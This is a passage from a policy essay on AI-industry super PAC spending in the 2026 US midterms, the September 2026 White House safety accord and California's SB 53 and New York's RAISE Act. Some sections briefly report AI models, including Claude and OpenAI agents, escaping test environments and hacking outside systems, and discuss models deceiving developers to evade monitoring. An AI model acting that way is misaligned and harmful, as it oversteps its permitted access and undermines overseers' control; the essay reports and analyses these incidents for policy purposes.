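Leading the Future's total income is hard to establish. Koltai puts it at $125 million from the Brockmans, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders. The group announced the same total in January 2026 for its whole network, including its non-profits, but NOTUS found only $50.3 million in the group's FEC filing for 2025. The three gifts in the table add up to $75 million. The $125 million figure probably includes pledges or untraceable donations to the non-profits.

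Some donors gave to only one of the party arms. The investor Ron Conway gave Think Big $500,000, and a company belonging to Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale gave American Mission $250,000.

Public First wants AI companies to disclose more about their work, but it discloses less about its own funding than the opposing network does. Its three super PACs received about $24 million through Public First Action, which makes the donors harder to identify.

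### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future took its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC network built by cryptocurrency companies and investors. Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's largest donors, and Vlasto is also Fairshake's spokesman. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as raising a very large fund, spending it against candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and giving to allies and possible allies in both parties.

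In 2024, crypto super PACs spent $40 million on the Ohio Senate race, in which Sherrod Brown, a Democrat and crypto skeptic, lost his seat. They also spent about $10 million each to help two other Democrats win Senate races. Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange Coinbase said afterwards that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Other industries have since taken up the method. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counts $517 million in corporate election spending months before the 2026 vote, more than the $461 million spent in the whole 2024 cycle.

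The model works mainly through fear. A legislator who believes that sponsoring an AI bill brings a one-in-ten chance of an $8 million campaign against her may drop the bill, even if the group spends nothing in her district. To make the threat believable, the group has to defeat a few opponents conspicuously, whereas a hedger doesn't need to defeat anyone.

The hedging formula from the research on company PACs doesn't distinguish hedging between parties from supporting allies in both. Leading the Future gave its Democratic and Republican arms $20 million each, so its hedging score in dollars is 1, the maximum. But the money was meant for Democrats and Republicans who shared its view of regulation, and the network spent heavily against a Democrat who did not.

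Crypto and AI groups also give smaller sums to candidates who are certain to win, and this part of their model resembles access giving. In The Intercept's podcast *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge suggested that the aim may be to gain a few friends in Congress, since members who can block a bill may be as useful as members who can pass one. This approach would suit Leading the Future less than a company that only wants to avoid regulation, because Leading the Future wants to override state laws, which takes a majority. Congress refused twice in 2025 to limit those laws.

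Voters would have learned little about this from the ads. Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns. One Think Big ad praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's two arms also tailored their treatment of Trump to the audience. None of the ads Koltai uses to illustrate this contrast mentions AI.

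### Where the money went

Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, keeps the fullest count of this spending. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, puts the AI super PACs' total at $79 million. Several smaller totals also circulated in the press, and they cover different groups, dates and types of race:

| Figure | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| $79 million | All AI super PACs in White's database, in primaries and general elections for 68 House and Senate seats | Filings to 3 November 2026 |
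| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Late October 2026 |
| $8.5 million | The same two networks, general election only | 26 October 2026 |
| 5 per cent | Share of AI super PACs' direct spending that went to contested general election races | Late October 2026 |

By White's count, $50.2 million of the $79 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. The Democratic lead comes almost entirely from the New York primary, where the two networks spent between $21 million and $23 million. Without that race, the total for each party is between $27 million and $29 million.

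White's Democratic total must also include the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against a Democrat in the New York primary, since that spending helped the other Democrats in the race. Only $838,000 in White's figures went to opposing Republicans' rivals, which is too little to include the $8 million.

These figures leave out state elections and most spending by non-profits. NOTUS explains that a non-profit can run an ad about a candidate's record on AI without reporting it to the FEC if the ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that by late September, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and non-profits tied to the industry. More than half of that does not appear in the congressional totals because the groups either had not spent it or spent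 it elsewhere.

### New York's 12th district

In its first two congressional races, Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores and supported Gober in Texas. Bores, co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, was running for an open House seat in Manhattan.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Sataua. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined figure for the two networks, $21.3 million. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, which made the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle. On 23 June, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

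Leading the Future had defeated its best-known opponent, as the Fairshake model requires. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described candidates who favored AI safety rules as "far from silenced" after that day's primaries. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He had reason to look for some good in his loss, but he was probably right that few people outside Albany would otherwise have heard of his bill.

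It is unclear how much the money affected the result. Bores lost even though his side outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. The attacks may have been unusually effective, or voters may have preferred Lasher for other reasons. The race was also less of a deterrent to other legislators than Leading the Future intended, because a member who sponsors an AI bill can expect millions of dollars in support from the other network as well as millions in attacks.

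### A retreat after the primaries

Leading the Future had backed candidates in nearly 30 races by late June. By 26 October, it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, less than a third of it on competitive races, although its network had $34 million in the bank. Public First had started spending on the general election only a few days before that date and had spent $1.1 million by then.

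Observers who spoke to Sledge blamed public opinion. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate. The Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against Leading the Future, paid for the poll. People also tend to tell pollsters they dislike money in politics, whether or not it changes their vote.

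A more ordinary explanation for part of the pattern is that the primary decides who takes the seat in a district that one party always wins. A group that wants to choose among Democrats or among Republicans should therefore spend most of its money on primaries. That accounts for the $50.7 million spent in primaries, but not for the small sums spent in close general elections, where crypto groups were spending tens of millions. Leading the Future may also have been saving money after Brockman withdrew his second gift. It did not answer The Intercept's questions, so all of these explanations come from outsiders or rivals.

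In late September, six weeks before a Democratic victory, Axios reported that Leading the Future was endorsing Democrats for the general election. The endorsements fit the original plan, since Think Big had existed since 2025 to support Democrats and had already spent more than $700,000 on one, Dan Koh, in a Massachusetts primary. But the polls may have influenced the timing, which could make the endorsements look like a late attempt to befriend the winners.

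Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that by October even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### South Carolina and the other results

The largest AI spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, faced the Democrat Annie Andrews. Sataua reports that American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centers, spent $4.8 million supporting Graham. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) gives a total of nearly $4.1 million for the primary runoff and general election combined. Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7.

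On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits opposition to data centers with shaping several important races. However, nobody has measured how many votes Graham lost over data centers, and people who object to them because of their electricity bills may have no opinion on safety testing.

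The table shows how AI money fared in this and other contested House and Senate races, using Sataua's and White's figures.

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from American Mission and Building the Future | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R), from American Mission | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later, from the Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (D) |
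| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D), from Think Big; $857,000 for Scott Singer (R), from Defending Our Values | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
| Alabama 2nd | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First's network | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado 8th | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First's network; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary, from You Can Push Back | Manny Rutinel (D) |
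| Nebraska, Senate | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), from Defending Our Values | Pete Ricketts (R) |

The Democrat won all six races in the table that had a Democratic candidate, whichever network backed them. In Florida, Leading the Future backed the Democrat and Public First backed the Republican. The national swing to the Democrats explains these results better than AI money or voters' views on AI regulation. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but two of the three Republicans it supported in these races also lost.

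Smaller groups also took part. You Can Push Back, which helped Rutinel, gets its money from the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen but focuses on AI regulation. On the other side, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future spent just over $1 million on Michigan's Republican Senate candidate and $810,000 on Senator Susan Collins in Maine, both of whom lost. The group also bought an ad in Kansas that promoted AI and warned voters about left-wing politicians who wanted to regulate it.

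### Why win rates mislead

After the election, the super PAC Fairshake claimed 86 wins in 93 races, or about 92 per cent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) divides the races by how close they were. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million backed losing candidates.

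A hypothetical AI super PAC spends $100,000 supporting each of 40 safe incumbents, who all win, and $4 million supporting each of four candidates in close races, who all lose. It can advertise a win rate of 91 per cent, even though 80 per cent of its money was spent on losing candidates.

White argues that AI groups also padded their records with safe seats. Races whose outcome was a foregone conclusion made up 61 per cent of the contests that crypto and AI groups entered but received 18 per cent of their combined spending, while competitive races, including primaries, received 72 per cent. The side backed by crypto or AI money lost nine of the 12 competitive general election races that had a result by the next morning. These combined figures mostly reflect crypto, which spent more than twice as much as AI, including $64 million on a failed second attempt to beat Sherrod Brown.

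White's criticism is right about the power to change elections but applies less well to access, because a donor can earn a senator's gratitude by supporting a candidate who is certain to win. Losing the expensive races is a serious problem, though, for a group that relies on fear. White makes this point about Fairshake after Brown's return to the Senate. It applies at least as strongly to Leading the Future, because the winner in its one famous victory was another supporter of AI safety.

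### Payments through Delaware companies

Leading the Future's affiliates disclose their donors but reveal much less about whom they pay. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) summarizes The Intercept's findings from FEC records. Since December 2025, American Mission has reported paying $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, a Delaware company. Think Big has paid $21.3 million to another, Lantern Production Consultants. Both companies were new, and the payments covered services as different as consulting, ad production and buying airtime.

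In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that this breaks the rule requiring political committees to disclose the consultants, pollsters and advertisers they pay. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the center, said such a wide mix of services suggests the two companies may be passing the money on to other firms, which might not want their names in the filings. If she is right, the public cannot tell whether a firm that makes anti-Trump ads for Think Big also makes pro-Trump ads for American Mission, or who else employs it.

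Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics are legal. The FEC has not ruled on the complaint because it still lacks enough commissioners to act. The records alone do not prove a violation.

### What voters can learn about safety promises

The spending shows fairly clearly which laws the donors want. Leading the Future's policies would probably lower the penalty for breaking the testing pledge in the earlier example, while Public First's would raise that penalty by turning more promises into legal duties. A company that helps pass such laws makes its own promises harder to break.

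A super PAC donation is weak evidence of whether a company will keep its safety promises. Brockman's gift to Leading the Future is better evidence of his own views than of OpenAI's safety tests. Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action and dropped its pause pledge 12 days later.

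## The September 2026 safety accord and the election that followed

On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. Trump had revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. The new pledges cover less ground than the ones companies made to the Biden White House in 2023, but they add an outside audit.

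### A month of calls to slow down

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In July, more than 1,100 people at AI companies, including some of these leaders' employees, had already signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

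Anthropic's Claude models had recently reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission in four cases, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed models that reached beyond their tests. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month in which 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good.

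On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On the day of the accord he promised not to "stifle" the technology, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

The executives could have slowed their own companies without Trump's help, but a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Anthropic had made that argument in February when it dropped its pause pledge. An executive risks little by calling for everyone to slow down while no mechanism exists to make that happen, so the call is weak evidence of what the company will do.

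OpenAI's actions on 29 September were mixed evidence of its commitment to safety. Basu reports that the company launched products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, but also that Altman said it would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

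### What the companies signed

The White House calls the agreement the Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It has one page of text and one page of signatures.

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Altman and Hassabis, who had backed the slowdown, did not sign, though colleagues signed for their companies. All the companies except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments to the Biden administration. Eleven of the sixteen companies that made those commitments, including Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign the accord.

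Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Trump's super PAC a year earlier, but donations were evidently not a condition of taking part. Anthropic also signed, although it does not appear in the accounts of inaugural or ballroom gifts and had lost its appeals court case against the Pentagon four days before the ceremony. It continued that dispute after signing, asking for a rehearing two weeks later.

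The accord has four layers of "controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the wording:

1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or enter computer systems "in unintended ways".
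2. **An internal team.** It checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses whether the same controls are working as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

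Suppose a company has software to detect models trying to leave a test environment, and an update accidentally disables part of it. The engineers in charge may not notice. The internal team should find the gap at its next check, and if it doesn't, the outside auditor should. The board committee should then make sure somebody repairs it. None of these layers requires the company to stop training the model in the meantime.

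In that respect the accord is weaker than the companies' earlier promises. In the Seoul commitments, all six had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below their own thresholds.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. The accord contains little about enforcement. It names no auditors and is not legally binding, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). The most detailed account, by the news agency ANI in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), mentions no duty to publish an audit, no government monitor, no end date and no consequence for a breach.

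### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. He compared it to a constitution and called it "a form of protection". A company that breaks the accord may lose respect, but the accord imposes no penalty. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance said that day that the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

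The last part of the accord says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", but each company commits to them whether or not a law requires it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to turn the agreement into laws or regulations. Basu calls the clause only a "vague reference" that keeps the possibility open, which fits Trump's remarks about self-policing better.

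People at the White House disagreed about what the accord was for. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership, which Basu took to mean that Sacks thought the job was finished. The Biden White House had described its 2023 voluntary pledges as a first step towards binding obligations, so the companies that signed them had reason to expect rules to follow. Companies that signed in 2026 could reasonably hope that the accord would take the place of rules.

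Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he named no members. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. Trump can dismiss Clayton and Bessent, though not the elected vice president, so the task force is unlikely to press companies harder than he wants. An independent board might have had more freedom, depending on who appointed it.

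### Compared with the 2023 commitments

| Subject | 2023 White House commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | People inside and outside the company attack new models to find weapons, hacking, self-copying and bias risks, among others | Internal controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, during training as well as deployment |
| Models that hack on their own | Not a separate promise | Controls to prevent it |
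| Sharing information | With governments and other companies | Regular meetings on standards and best practices |
| Security of model weights | Protect unreleased weights | None |
| Flaws that outsiders find | Reward people who report them | None |
| Marking AI-made images and sound | Develop watermarks or similar tools | None |
| Public reports | One for each major new model | None |
| Harms to society | Priority for research on discrimination, privacy and similar harms | None |
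| AI for large problems | Build it | None |
| Checks on compliance | None | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee |
| Duration | Until regulations on the same issues come into force | No end date |
| Penalty for breach | None | None |

The accord keeps only two of the eight Biden promises and weakens both. Companies still promise to look for dangerous capabilities, but the accord does not require red-teaming by outsiders. It also keeps the promise that companies will cooperate with one another, without mentioning sharing information with the government.

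Some of the omissions fit an electoral explanation. The administration had attacked "woke AI", so it is no surprise that research on discrimination disappeared. Politics is a less obvious reason to omit the security of model weights, which would interest any government worried about Chinese spies. The accord is also very short and may have focused on that summer's incidents, since the promise about models that hack looks like a direct response to them.

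The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, so the 2023 commitments remain in effect for the five companies that signed both. Google is therefore still committed, on paper, to publishing a report on each major new model. If Congress turned only the four layers into law, a company might argue that the 2023 commitments had ended, even though the law would cover only some of the same issues.

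### What an audit can establish

The 2023 commitments gave outsiders no reliable way to tell whether a company had complied, so Wang and colleagues had to score the signatories on public evidence alone. An auditor with access to a company's systems could also see whether it had kept a promise without publishing evidence of it.

The auditor under the accord checks only whether a company's controls work as the company intended. Suppose a company plans to review any model that scores 90 per cent or higher on a biological weapons test. The company passes the audit if it runs the test and a score of 90 triggers a review, even if a model that scores 80 is already dangerous. The Seoul commitments had the same weakness because they let each company choose its own thresholds.

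The accord also doesn't specify who is qualified to be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that rules would protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. If one firm spends three months testing a company's monitoring and another spends a week reading its policy documents for a tenth of the price, the accord lets the company hire the second. Both writers have a commercial interest in formal standards (Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits), but they are right about the incentive, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one.

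The findings then go to the company's directors. Zuckerberg described the same route at the White House, saying that auditors would check the companies' procedures and report to their boards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Large companies check their financial accounts in a similar way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside firm and a board committee. But unlike the accord, the law requires listed companies to publish the outside firm's opinion on their accounts and sets standards for the firm.

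So the accord fixes about half of the flaw. Someone outside a company's management should now learn whether the company kept its commitments, but customers, researchers and voters may not. Better detection also achieves little when a breach has few consequences. In the earlier example of a testing pledge, a company whose government does not plan to regulate is better off breaking the pledge even if an auditor is certain to catch it.

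The audits create written records, so they could still matter more than the signatories expect. From January 2027, House Democrats will be able to subpoena documents, and a report showing that a company knew about a failed control could embarrass the company in a way that a missing web page never did. That risk might also tempt companies to ask their auditors for less detail.

### A separate government review

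Another voluntary arrangement covers part of what the accord leaves out. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on government review of advanced AI systems before their release. Newsday reports that the government has 30 days for each review, less than some in the industry had expected. Trump had refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May because he feared it would get in the way of the American lead over China.

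The order preserves some of the contact with government that companies promised in 2023, and it shows that Trump did not object to every kind of safety check before the autumn. But outsiders could not tell how it worked. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from an AI policy advocacy group and its allies, asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework behind the order and criticized the process for being confidential. A company could pass a review, fail it or decline to take part without the public knowing.

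### Deadlines after the election

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, a month after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Clayton's task force met the six companies and agreed a timetable. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) credits the news outlet Semafor with the first report. The accord included Musk's company xAI, but the White House's list has another of his companies, SpaceX, in its place.

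- By 31 December 2026, each company must set up its internal team and hire an outside auditor.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies must establish minimum standards for their controls. The exact day comes from Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying a White House statement.
- The board reviews also have January dates, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

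These plans do not yet show compliance, but they make part of the accord much easier to check, since a company will either have an auditor on 1 January or not. Faisal points out that companies still face no penalty for missing the deadline. The order of the deadlines is also slightly odd, because companies must hire auditors a month before settling the standards for the controls those auditors will examine.

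The timetable might have been meant to show the new Congress that voluntary measures were working. That would suit both Trump and companies that want to avoid a law, but no participant is known to have given this reason. It may instead have been a routine next step, since Trump had announced the task force a month before the vote and the accord's promises needed dates at some point.

The president's position changed only slightly. Reuters reported that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. According to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The election gave Democrats the power to investigate AI companies, but the president still opposed strict rules and could veto a new AI law.

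In September, OpenAI supported two federal audit bills and Leading the Future endorsed Democrats. Both moves could also look like preparation for a Democratic Congress, but the Hugging Face attack explains the first at least as well, and the super PAC's original plan to back both parties explains the second at least as well. OpenAI's support is more interesting because the bills would make a voluntary promise it made that month legally binding.

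### Amodei's plan for binding rules

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed the kind of law that the accord had left for later. The law would require frontier AI companies to undergo risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside their laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

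Amodei opposes a general pause, so companies would still compete under this proposal, but more slowly and with someone outside the company able to stop a dangerous project. That would address the accord's main weakness. It would also answer the argument Anthropic made when it dropped its pause pledge, since a legal delay would apply to its American rivals too. The delay would not bind Chinese developers, however, and Trump has objected to strict rules mainly on the grounds that the United States could fall behind China.

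Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. The criticism has some merit, because a company worth more than a trillion dollars can easily pay for evaluators and risk assessments, while a start-up trying to catch up may struggle to. Anthropic could also benefit if customers took government approval as a sign of quality. But the waiting period and the power to block training would first restrict whichever company had the strongest models, and Anthropic's were among the strongest. A company that only wanted an advantage over smaller rivals would have little reason to ask for either. How much the plan would protect large companies depends on details such as the size at which its rules begin to apply.

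The election does not explain Amodei's position, because he had called for a slowdown while Republicans held both chambers, and since February Anthropic had been funding a group that campaigns for regulation. The election may have encouraged him to offer a detailed plan in November, but Democrats could not pass it into law without Republican votes. A company gives up less by supporting a law that is unlikely to pass than by obeying one, so the proposal is better evidence of what Amodei wants than of what Anthropic would do without such a law.

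## When a pledge becomes a legal duty

The companies that signed the September 2026 accord face no penalty for breaking it, but California can fine a large AI company for breaking its own safety promises. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has allowed such fines since it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Lawmakers then weakened SB 53 too. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, their concessions to opponents included dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million.

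### What SB 53 requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to companies whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up worth billions of dollars is therefore exempt from most of the law if its revenue is below that threshold.

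A large developer must:

1. Publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights.
2. Comply with that framework.
3. Publish a report with each new model that summarizes the risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part.
4. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months.
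5. Report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
6. Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Smaller developers of frontier models only have to publish a basic report with each model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

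The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A safety researcher who finds that the company has broken a promise therefore has a protected way to report it, though the protection does not cover leaks to the press.

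Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) suggests that this may be trivial for large companies and notes that injured people cannot sue under the act. If the figures in the earlier testing-pledge example are in millions of dollars, a company under a government with no plans to regulate pays $10 million to keep its pledge and $4 million to break it. One maximum fine raises the cost of breaking it to $5 million, so keeping the pledge would be cheaper only if the company faced at least seven such fines. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so a court might find seven in a single careless release, or only one.

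The law is also weak on detecting violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### Whether a company may still weaken its framework

A company may weaken its framework at any time without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the company has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no minimum standard for the thresholds or safeguards.

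Suppose a company's framework bars the release of any model that scores above 50 on a test of biological weapons knowledge, and its new model scores 60. Releasing the model under that limit would break the law, but the company could raise the limit to 70, release the model the next day, and take up to 30 days to publish its reasons for the change. It would still have to publish a summary of the model's risk assessment by the time it releases the model, so it could not hide the risk entirely.

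SB 53 therefore penalizes a company that ignores its promise more than one that withdraws it. It still improves on the Seoul commitments, under which a company could do either without a fine. A public justification also gives staff and journalists something to challenge.

A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document the law covers. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. SB 53 therefore did not clearly apply to the pause pledge that Anthropic dropped two months later. Even if it had applied, Anthropic would have met the law's 30-day deadline for explaining a change, because it published its reasons the day the change took effect.

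SB 53 would not have helped Anthropic much against the Pentagon either. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

### SB 53's first year

The first public accusation came within six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating obliged OpenAI to add protections against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work.

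OpenAI replied that the protections applied only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no fine is publicly known. The dispute shows that precise wording matters more once a promise is enforceable, because a company benefits from its own poor drafting if a court accepts that the framework was ambiguous.

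The Hugging Face attack in July was a more serious test. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, model weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
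- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Nobody reported deaths or anything close to $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three categories. The fourth is more debatable because it depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how much their behavior raised the risk of a catastrophe. Under the same definitions, a company would not have to report the theft of its most powerful model as long as nobody got hurt.

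In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request came a month after the attack and three months before the midterms, so the attack is a more obvious explanation than the midterms.

The law has probably done more so far to produce information than to punish anyone. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it largely as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The report recommends that California expand its capacity for outside assessment and make sure it is told about serious incidents. Some of the people who worked on the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not entirely independent of it.

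### New York, Illinois and the European Union

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a stricter bill than California's. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

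Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act no longer bars risky releases. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that it now closely follows California's SB 53, with a few important differences. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, which might let New York respond to new risks without waiting for its legislature. The super PAC Leading the Future spent millions of dollars opposing Alex Bores, the act's co-author, after most of the act's content had been settled.

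The EU's code of practice, which Meta refused to sign, is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter is for the most capable models, those that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

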